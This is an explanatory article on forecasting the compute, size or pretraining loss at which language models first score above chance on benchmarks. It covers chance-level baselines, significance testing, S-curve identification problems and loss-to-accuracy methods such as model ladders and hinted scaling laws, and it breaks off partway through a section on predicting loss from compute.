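# Forecasting when larger language models will first beat chance on a benchmark

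## What it means for a model to exceed chance

Emergence prediction is the attempt to estimate how large a language model must be to do better than guessing on a given test, using only smaller models that do not yet do so. A language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This first, general stage of learning is called pretraining, and its compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Developers measure the size of the network by its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which run into the billions in large models.

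A model's score in pretraining is its loss, the average over many tokens of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. It falls smoothly as models grow, so a developer can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to that decline and forecast a model's loss before training it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude.

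Researchers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced one of the best known, MMLU, which consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on it by few-shot prompting: the prompt contains up to five solved questions from a subject, followed by a new one, and the network itself is not changed. The model gives a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about the 25% expected from blind guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%.

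### Two claims in one definition

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance until models reach some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei later counted more than 100 tasks that fit this definition.

The definition in the 2022 paper also claims that the ability "cannot be predicted" by extrapolating from small models, because they show no sign of it. Anyone with the scores can check the first claim, which describes a curve, but the second is about forecasting methods and becomes false once someone finds a good enough one. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* combined the two claims by calling a task emergent when it "unpredictably surges from random performance to above-random". Under that wording, an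 ability would no longer count as emergent once someone had forecast it successfully, which seems a poor way to define the term.

Other sciences define emergence without requiring it to be sudden or unpredictable. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie adds that nobody has established that unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for such novelty. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell object to using the word for a jump in a test score. They argue that in complexity science, a system shows emergence when it permits a new and shorter description that still predicts its behaviour, whether or not the change is abrupt. They are probably right about the word, but a score that jumps is still awkward for planners. The survey *Emergent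 Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also reviews a dispute over whether the jump is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

### Three-digit addition

The usual example comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. It tested eight models of increasing size on 2,000 random addition problems, each with two whole numbers below 1,000. The prompt included 50 solved examples, and only the exact answer counted as correct.

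| Parameters | Correct out of 2,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3 | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 9 | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 6 | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 11 | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 15 | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 18 | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 168 | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 1,608 | 80.4% |

Wei and colleagues put the threshold at the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 8% and took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. Krakauer and colleagues, retelling the same result, describe that 8% as a slight improvement and the largest model's 80% as the sudden one. The largest model took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 times as much. The two readings of the same eight numbers therefore give thresholds an order of magnitude apart, depending on how large an improvement the reader requires.

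The threshold also depends on the model and how it was trained. Wei and colleagues report that, on a related arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but Google's LaMDA did so only at 10²³. They warn that better training data may lower the figure, and later results support this. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% accuracy on simple addition for open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had no arithmetic-specific training. The kind of training matters as well. Hendrycks and colleagues found that UnifiedQA, a model already trained on other question-answering datasets, reached 29.3% on MMLU with only 60 million parameters. A threshold forecast therefore applies to one family of models, tested in one way.

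### Chance level

Chance level is the score a system can reach without any skill at the task, defined here as the highest expected score of any rule that never reads the question. With four options and an answer key that uses each letter equally often, chance level is 25%. With five options, as in CommonsenseQA, it is 20%, which *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) uses as its baseline.

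If questions have different numbers of options, the guessing score is the average of 1/*m* over all questions, where *m* is the number of options in each. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) used this average as its baseline and found that two small models, which scored 21.9% and 31.0%, were not significantly above it. If one letter is correct more often than the others, always choosing that letter beats random guessing.

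When a model must write its own answer, chance is near zero but seldom exactly zero. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems with free-response numerical answers. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that always giving the most common answer in GSM8K's training set scores 2.6%, so a model that scores 2.5% has not shown that it can do arithmetic.

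The same reasoning applies to the addition example. The most common sum of two random whole numbers from 0 to 999 is 999, which comes up once in a thousand problems, so always answering 999 should get about two of the 2,000 problems right. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18 right. Luck would produce that less than once in a billion tries, so by the strict definition this model was already above chance while still on the "flat" part of the curve. However, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that 17 of the 2,000 problems appeared in the training text, so the model could in principle have gotten nearly all of the 18 by recall rather than skill.

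Some benchmarks avoid accuracy altogether. CoLA asks whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable, and most evaluations of it use the Matthews correlation:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN count the correct "acceptable" and "unacceptable" verdicts, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), which introduced CoLA, explains that verdicts unrelated to the truth have an average correlation of zero whatever the proportion of acceptable sentences, whereas a classifier can raise its accuracy by favoring the majority answer. If 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable, calling all of them acceptable gives 70% accuracy but a correlation that is set to zero by convention. One classifier in the CoLA paper judged 66% of sentences from unfamiliar sources correctly but had a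 correlation of only 0.063.

Even when the chance level is settled, whether a model exceeds it can depend on the scoring rule. According to *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model beats chance on MMLU when the probabilities of the full answer texts are compared, but not when those of the answer letters are. A forecast of when models will beat chance therefore has to fix the scoring rule in advance.

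### When a score counts as above chance

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and a model that guesses will score above chance about half the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. If each answer is scored right or wrong, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* independent questions is then √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *s*.

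Hendrycks and colleagues report that MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions. At chance accuracy of 25%, the standard error on that set is a little under 0.4 percentage points. On 100 questions, the minimum for a single MMLU subject, it is 4.3 points. A model therefore has to score roughly 33.5% on a 100-question test to fall outside the 95% interval around chance, but only 25.8% on the full test set.

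Taken literally, that criterion makes GPT-3's 26.0% on MMLU a success, since it is about 2.7 standard errors above chance. Hendrycks and colleagues still call it near-random, with good reason. The formula assumes that questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. MMLU's questions are also grouped, more loosely, by subject. The results by discipline also look odd. The smallest GPT-3 scored 30.9% on social science, while the next size up scored 21.6%, well below chance. A bias towards certain answer letters, combined with an uneven answer key, could produce such swings without any knowledge of social science. With enough questions, the effect of such a bias becomes statistically significant, so a threshold needs to include a minimum size of improvement as well as a significance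 test.

Testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If 20 models are all guessing and each is tested at the 5% level, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming their errors are independent. This biases the estimated threshold for emergence downward, because a researcher who records the first model to pass will sometimes record a small one that was lucky. Testing each model at 0.25% instead (5% divided by 20) brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but misses more small real gains. The correction can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant after the correction. Random differences between training runs add further noise, which none of these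 formulas covers.

Choosing the best of several prompts can also make a model that is only guessing appear to beat chance, and this is harder to notice. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers. The number of correct answers from one guesser follows a binomial distribution. If *F*(*k*) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* right, then *F*(*k*)ᵗ is the probability that all *t* of them do, and the expected best score can be calculated from that. On 100 two-option questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno ran six models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 small tasks, picking the best of up to 200 prompts each time. Of 255 results above ordinary chance, 56 did not beat the stricter baseline.

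A model that beats chance on a benchmark's development questions, which researchers may use freely while adjusting their prompts, may not beat it on the held-back test. On Word in Context, a two-option test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored around 55% on the development questions and 49.4% on the held-back test.

### The forecasting problem

Snell and colleagues turned this into a well-defined task. The forecaster starts with models that still score at chance under few-shot prompting, which can be finished models or checkpoints (copies saved partway through a training run). The forecaster may train these models further or inspect their probabilities, but may not use any model that already beats chance. The forecaster then predicts the point at which the few-shot score will rise above chance, with a probability distribution around it to express the uncertainty.

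Grading such a forecast requires a true threshold, which only the larger models can supply. Snell and colleagues use pretraining loss, *L*, as the measure of scale and fit this curve to the scores of small and large models together:

score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

The score stays at the floor *B* while the loss is above the threshold *E*, then rises linearly with slope *A* as the loss falls further. Because every model contributes to the fit, one lucky checkpoint hardly changes the threshold. Models can still be reclassified in hindsight. On GSM8K, three of the small checkpoints were past the fitted threshold, although each scored under 3%. The researchers kept them among the inputs, reasoning that anyone without access to the larger models would have considered them pre-emergence.

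Predicting when a model will first exceed chance is much harder than predicting a score that has already begun to rise, because a forecaster can extend a rising curve. Snell and colleagues cite work by OpenAI that did so across a thousandfold increase in compute, whereas their own forecasts from chance-level scores reached about fourfold at best. When every score is at chance, the forecaster can infer that the threshold lies somewhere beyond the largest model tested, but very little about how far. For example, after GPT-3 failed to beat chance on Word in Context, its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and suggested building a different kind of model. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later rose above chance without the proposed architectural changes, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

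## Why accuracy at chance level cannot simply be extrapolated

Accuracy on a benchmark often follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases. It stays flat at chance level, rises, then flattens again near the best possible score. Forecasting the rise from the flat part requires estimating how far along the curve the small models are. But very different curves have almost the same flat part, so the observations fit many estimates equally well, which statisticians call an identification problem.

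### Two curves a hundredfold apart

Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test follows the formula

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−4(*x* − *m*)))

Here *x* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, so *x* = 22 means 10²² FLOP. The midpoint *m* is the value of *x* at which accuracy is halfway between chance and 100%, and the 4 sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a forecaster has tested a model at *x* = 22 and wants to find *m*. The table shows the model's expected score for four possible midpoints. It assumes a test of 14,079 questions, the same size as MMLU. On a test that size, a score must reach about 25.8% to be distinguishable from guessing.

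| Midpoint *m* | Expected accuracy at 10²² FLOP | Correct answers beyond guessing | Compute at which expected accuracy reaches 25.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 26.35% | 190 | 7 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 24 | 25.03% | 3.5 | 7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 25 | 25.0005% | 0.06 | 7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 26 | 25.00001% | 0.001 | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A chance-level score does rule out the first row, because the number of correct answers a guesser gets has a standard deviation of about 51, so a surplus of 190 would be hard to miss. A surplus of 3.5 is too small to detect. Telling *m* = 24 from *m* = 26 would take about 11 million independent questions, and even then the expected gap would be only 1.96 standard errors. Yet the developer needs seven times more compute to see the score move if *m* is 24, and seven hundred times more if it is 26.

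Testing even smaller models hardly helps, because in the flat part of this curve the surplus over chance shrinks about 55-fold for every tenfold cut in compute. The example also makes forecasting easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes the forecaster knows how steep the curve is. A curve twice as steep with its midpoint at 23 gives the same 25.03% at *x* = 22. A flat line, for a skill that the models will never learn, gives nearly the same score. Forecasters therefore need evidence other than chance-level scores to estimate how far off the threshold is.

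Forecasters often transform accuracy to turn the S-curve into a straight line that is easier to extend. For this curve, the logarithm of (accuracy − 0.25)/(1 − accuracy) equals 4(*x* − *m*). Near chance, the transformation greatly magnifies noise. A guessing model could easily score 25.4%, 25.01% or 24.99% on the test in the table. Solving for *m* gives 23.3 from a score of 25.4% and 24.2 from 25.01%, an eightfold difference in compute. *m* can't be calculated from 24.99%, because a negative number has no logarithm. Forecasters must then discard such scores or adjust them by hand.

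Extrapolation is easier on tasks with free-form answers, because even a rare success is informative. If the same curve ran from 0 to 100%, a model at *x* = 22 would succeed on about one attempt in 3,000 with *m* = 24, and one in 9 million with *m* = 26. With *m* = 24, about 9,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Lucky guesses obscure these rare successes on benchmarks such as GSM8K, where giving the same answer to every question scores 2.6%, and the number of attempts needed soon becomes impractical for harder tasks.

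Real models show the same failure. When scores carry so little signal, a fitted curve can miss badly in either direction. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fits an S-curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition. Both scores were near zero, and the curve predicted close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The paper also fits the same kind of curve to GSM8K scores from Delphi, a series of open models that differ in training compute. Fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the curve underestimated the 10²³ FLOP model's score of 25.9% by 13 points. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

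### Extending scores that have begun to rise

Several groups have nonetheless forecast benchmark scores well, some across large differences in scale. The thousandfold extrapolation by OpenAI that Snell and colleagues cite was a forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over problems and extended a power law fitted to smaller models. A problem that a small model never solves has a pass rate of zero, which has no finite logarithm, so the method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally. OpenAI also noted that results on single problems can get worse with scale while the average improves smoothly.

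Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, proposed a formula that goes straight from compute to accuracy:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

*C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. They estimated chance accuracy by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. They then fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points across twelve benchmarks and was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points.

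These are good forecasts, but they leave out the flat part of the curve. The fits include only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. On the table's curve with *m* = 24, a model would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to qualify, roughly three times what it takes to reach 25.8%. By the time the formula can be fitted, models have already passed that threshold. Krajewski and colleagues warn that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a level of compute that varies by task. The training text also matters. When they switched to C4, a collection of web pages, their models stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

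More recent work extends the approach to whole training runs. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, start from the observation that the loss curves of large and small models, suitably rescaled, fall on top of one another. They write the loss of a model partway through training as

loss = (1 − Φ) × *L*₀ + Φ × (*L*\* + α*C*^β)

The expression in the last brackets is an ordinary scaling law for the loss at the end of training. *C* is the compute of the full run, *L*\* is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and α and β are fitted constants. Φ is the shape that the loss curves share, and it falls to 1 by the end of training. *L*₀ is a constant that makes the curves line up. For MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the formula predicted the final loss to within 0.3% when extrapolated about 130-fold in compute, though Bu and colleagues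 used three early checkpoints of the large model itself to fit the shape.

Bu and colleagues also apply the same idea to accuracy on benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. They use the transformation from the worked example, with a floor *a* in place of 0.25, and fit a power law to the result. The curves match the scores closely, but only for models that had already been tested. The held-out forecasts in *Universal scaling law* are all of loss. The law also cannot represent an accuracy at or below the floor. Its success with loss is therefore no evidence that it can predict when models will first beat chance.

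Another option is to forecast without a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-curves. Part of its advantage may come from tasks where scores level off or decline, which an S-curve cannot follow. But accuracy that has stayed at chance is as uninformative to a neural network as to a formula, so any sign of a coming rise would have to come from the token losses or from patterns the network learned from other models.

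### From compute to loss to accuracy

The alternative to fitting accuracy directly is to predict a large model's loss from its compute, which is the reliable step, and then convert that loss into a benchmark score. The forecaster derives the conversion from small models whose loss and score are both known.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the conversion they used

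error = ε − *k* × exp(−γ*L*)

where error is the share of wrong answers averaged over many tasks, *L* is the loss on general text, and ε, *k* and γ are fitted constants. At high loss the error levels off near ε, and it falls faster and faster as the loss improves. With a twentieth of the compute of their 6.9-billion-parameter model, they predicted its average error over 17 tasks to within 0.05% of the true value.

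The accuracy of these forecasts depends a good deal on the choice of tasks and models. From an evaluation suite of 46 tasks, Gadre and colleagues kept the 17 on which at least one model of about 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points. This suits their aim of measuring "signal, not noise", but it removes the tasks that matter here. When they left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest in the fit, the forecast error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Single tasks were much harder to forecast than the average across tasks. On HellaSwag, the forecasts missed by 26% to 82% of the true error rate, depending on the training text.

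They report that the average stays predictable when all 46 tasks are included. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a task on which both the small and the large models guess adds only a constant that any method can predict. A sudden rise on one task also has little effect on an average over 46 tasks.

While developing Llama 3, Meta used two steps to forecast accuracy on a single task, ARC-Challenge, which is a set of school science questions. It related compute to the loss on the correct answers, then used an S-curve to convert that loss into accuracy. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) later used this method on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. It reports that a run with eight times the largest compute used in the fit landed on the predicted curves for both loss and a combined benchmark score.

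Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, turned the recipe into a cheap general procedure. A model ladder is a set of small models that share the large model's design and training data and differ only in scale. Theirs had 16 rungs, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each size trained on four different amounts of text. The two steps are

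task loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

accuracy = *a* / (1 + exp(−*k*(task loss − *L*₀))) + *b*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The task loss measures how improbable the text of the correct answer is under the model. The remaining letters are constants fitted for each benchmark. The whole ladder used 1% of the compute of the two models it was meant to predict, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters.

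For the 13-billion-parameter model, the ladder predicted 51.3% on MMLU and 52.7% on ARC-Challenge, and the true scores were 51.6% and 63.8%. Its average error over eight benchmarks was 4.2 points. Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-step methods suffer because errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted accuracy. In their comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two-step versions. Bhagia and colleagues found the reverse on MMLU and HellaSwag. Krajewski and colleagues held the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, while the ladder did not. Both used scores that were already improving, so their disagreement has little bearing on when a model will first beat chance.

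Three choices kept the ladder away from chance-level scores:

- Bhagia and colleagues dropped two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores on them did not rise steadily within the ladder.
- They scored questions by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts. With lettered options, the ability to answer appears only at several billion parameters, so every rung would have been guessing.
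- They added an invented data point to each fit, with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%, partly because the fit could break down when the ladder models were "too small to start doing well on certain tasks".

The comparison between scoring formats is the most informative, because the MMLU questions stay the same. One format gives a forecast accurate to within a percentage point, while the other would have left the forecaster with the same problem as in the worked example, even with the same small models. Adding the invented point doesn't solve that problem either. It fixes the top of the S-curve, but many curves that pass through it rise above chance at different places.

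### How often the trend holds

The forecasts above are mostly for tasks that the forecasters had reason to think would scale predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the results of Gadre and colleagues, checking for each of the 46 tasks whether the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. The fit was close on 18 tasks (39%). They sorted the other 28 into five groups: scores that fell with scale, rose and fell, improved but very noisily, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden breakthrough.

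The figure of 39% describes how well a line fits known scores, and forecasts could do better or worse. It also depends on the range of models. A task with no trend below 7 billion parameters may start improving only at a larger size, but nobody can tell from the flat scores whether it ever will. Still, most tasks in a suite of standard benchmarks were irregular, so a forecaster should not assume a regular curve without checking.

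A task's trend can also change with the setup. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. On CoQA, which tests answers in a conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models reached good scores at a higher loss. The models and their answers were the same in both cases.

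They also compared ten tasks that appear both in the study by Gadre and colleagues and in DataDecide, a separate project from which they evaluated 200 checkpoints. Three tasks behaved differently:

- CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The version used by Gadre and colleagues had fewer answer choices.
- BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide, whose checkpoints covered too narrow a range of losses, but a visible one in the wider range of the other study.
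- MMLU improved in both, with quite different amounts of noise and differently shaped curves.

CommonsenseQA was among the 17 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had kept because a small model beat chance on them. So these methods need accuracy above chance, but that does not guarantee a curve that can be extrapolated.

### Tests from below the threshold

Very few studies have tried to predict above-chance scores from scores at chance level. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, gathered 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, and trained neural networks and decision trees to fill in missing ones. The best predictors explained more than 95% of the variation and did almost as well on tasks labelled emergent. But the missing results were scattered at random, so the training data usually already included the jump, either in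 a related model or with a different number of examples in the prompt. Forecasts for the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models from the smaller ones were much worse. In other hard tests, the predictor sometimes forecast jumps that did not happen. The study also excluded every task on which all models scored zero.

The clearest success comes from van Adrichem and colleagues, who made the benchmark easier until small models could do part of it. They gave the models hints of adjustable strength *H*. One kind of hint shows the model the opening part of a correct solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. Then they fitted a single curve to all the scores:

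accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) / (1 + exp(−(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))))

*C* is the logarithm of compute, *F* is the floor, *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and the βs are fitted constants. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

This avoids the identification problem because a hint has the same effect in the formula as extra compute, shifting the curve towards smaller models. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K, whereas without hints the series stayed at the floor until 10²² FLOP. The forecaster can measure how steep the curve is and how far each increase in *H* shifts it, then extrapolate back to *H* = 0. This method assumes that the rate at which hints substitute for compute stays constant, which held better for some models and kinds of hint than for others.

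The method used the teacher and models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points. Without hints, the models in the fit scored at most 2%, below the 2.6% that always giving the same answer would score. The forecast was therefore made from about a hundredfold below the compute at which the series rose above that baseline, compared with roughly fourfold for Snell and colleagues.

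However, the two results are not directly comparable. Snell and colleagues forecast a threshold rather than a score, and their rules would bar the teacher used here, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because it could do the task and was given the solution. Hints without a teacher meet those rules but work less well over long extrapolations. When van Adrichem and colleagues extrapolated beyond ten times the compute, one kind of hint gave predictions well below the true scores and the other gave predictions well above them, so they averaged the two. That average beat an ordinary S-curve in 17 of 19 tests on the largest model of each family, and on Qwen2.5 it cut the error from 88 points to 3. The method also needs a correct written solution to every question, and Delphi was the only one of the five model families built as a true ladder with one training recipe.

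## What to count as scale: compute, size or pretraining loss

Forecasting the point of emergence requires a measure of scale, which could be the number of parameters, the training compute or the pretraining loss. Two models can have the same value on one measure and very different values on another, so the choice affects whether a threshold found with small models will hold for large ones.

Parameter counts are the easiest figures to find, but they leave out how long a model trained. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained several models with up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on MMLU and GSM8K. Another model with 6 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, rose above chance on both benchmarks, so no threshold in parameters can describe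 all these results.

Compute depends on the amount of training text. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. But 6 × 10²² FLOP will train either 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the two models will generally end with different losses. Compute also doesn't measure the quality of the text. Meta's LLaMA-13B used less compute than the largest GPT-3 and still beat it on MMLU, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training tokens and better filtering.

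Pretraining loss measures what training achieved, whatever went into it. The argument for using it as the axis has three premises:

1. Models with equal loss get equal scores, whatever their size.
2. Checkpoints from one training run can therefore stand in for separately trained models.
3. A developer can predict a large model's loss from its compute before training it.

If all three hold, a forecaster can use low-compute checkpoints to estimate the loss at which scores will rise above chance, then work out how much compute it takes to reach that loss.

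### Equal loss, equal scores

The main evidence that equal loss means equal scores comes from Du and colleagues, who trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text. All the models used the same network design and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the researchers tested them about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

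On each of twelve benchmarks, the scores of models of all sizes fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against loss. On eight of them, including HellaSwag, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then climbed. These four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. They are not four independent observations of the threshold, because two of them are the same problems in different languages and the other two are both multiple-choice exams.

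Pretraining loss may not determine benchmark scores. The probability that a model gives to the right answer is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is its total loss on that answer's tokens. But pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower it by improving on ordinary prose without improving at arithmetic.

A model can have a lower loss than another and still be less accurate. Suppose two models each choose between two tokens ten times. The first always gives the right token a probability of 0.51, so it gets all ten right with an average loss of 0.67 nats. The second gives the right token 0.95 eight times and 0.3 twice, so its average loss is only 0.28 nats, but it gets two wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that choosing the model with the lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, does not always select the more accurate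 one, because a gain in confidence can outweigh a shortfall in accuracy.

Among models trained in the same way, such reversals seem uncommon. In the three large runs, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA but only −0.80 on MMLU. A correlation of −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a higher score. Some of the weakness on MMLU is unavoidable because scores at chance level are mostly noise, but it still means that the evidence for using loss is least precise on the benchmarks where forecasters most need it.

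Du and colleagues also checked the pattern on Meta's LLaMA models, using losses and scores read off published graphs. Most points from models of 7 to 65 billion parameters again fell on one curve. None of the six benchmarks in those graphs was among the four with a threshold, so this check supports the general link between loss and scores but not the claim about the loss at which emergence happens.

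### Comparing losses across models

A loss in nats per token depends on both the text and the tokenizer. Suppose a model's tokenizer averages four characters per token and its loss is 2.0 nats per token, or 0.5 nats per character. Another model that predicts the same text equally well, but averages five characters per token, has a loss of 2.5 nats per token. Measuring loss per character removes this difference, as long as both models are tested on the same text.

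The 2.2-nat threshold that Du and colleagues found therefore cannot be applied to other models. Meta's Llama 2 models all reached losses of 1.75 nats or lower on their own training text, but we cannot tell from those figures how far past the Chinese-English threshold they are.

Snell and colleagues compared two series of models trained on different text, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, by measuring the loss of both on held-out pages from C4. Even on this common scale, the V2 models left chance level at a higher loss than the V1 models on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They take this as a sign that the V2 training text was better, which is plausible. It also means that two models with the same loss on the same test text can have different benchmark scores if they were trained on different text. The comparison of C4 and RedPajama models in the previous section showed the same problem.

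The premise therefore needs the condition that the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss continued to correspond to capability across changes in scale, training settings, network design and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data did not change. That is a wider range of changes than Du and colleagues tested. Snell and colleagues were more cautious, warning that models with very different designs, or models trained to imitate another model, might have different capabilities at the same loss.

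A threshold measured on today's small models applies to a future model only if the developer trains it on much the same mixture of text. This condition is hard to meet because developers improve their training text from one generation to the next.

### Checkpoints in place of separate models

To fit a curve, a forecaster needs models at many levels of loss, and training each one from scratch takes a lot of compute. Checkpoints from a single run provide these models with almost no extra compute, because the run passes through all those levels on the way to its final loss. Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA V1 models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and found that models of different sizes performed similarly at the same loss, both with few-shot prompting and after finetuning. They concluded that evenly spaced checkpoints from one run work as well as separate models.

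A checkpoint differs slightly from a small finished model, which is a reason for caution. Developers usually lower the loss towards the end of a run by reducing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't had that improvement, so its loss will be higher than that of a model designed to stop at the same number of tokens. This doesn't matter if loss alone determines the score, and Du and colleagues found that checkpoints from their 28 smaller runs followed the same trend as the finished models, with more scatter.

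Du and colleagues report one clear exception, which also involves checkpoints. In the first tenth of its training, while its loss was still above 1.8 nats, LLaMA-65B scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that Meta had smoothed its published curves, which distorts the earliest points most, but they did not have the checkpoints to check. Until someone tests this, it seems safer to leave out the very early part of a run.

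### Predicting loss from compute

Most scaling laws for loss have the same form as the model ladder's formula for task loss:

loss = ε + ζ/*N*^ι + η/*D*^κ

The Greek letters are fitted constants, and ε is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. If the developer divides compute *C* optimally between model size and amount of text, the part of the loss above ε is proportional to *C* raised to the power −ικ/(ι + κ).

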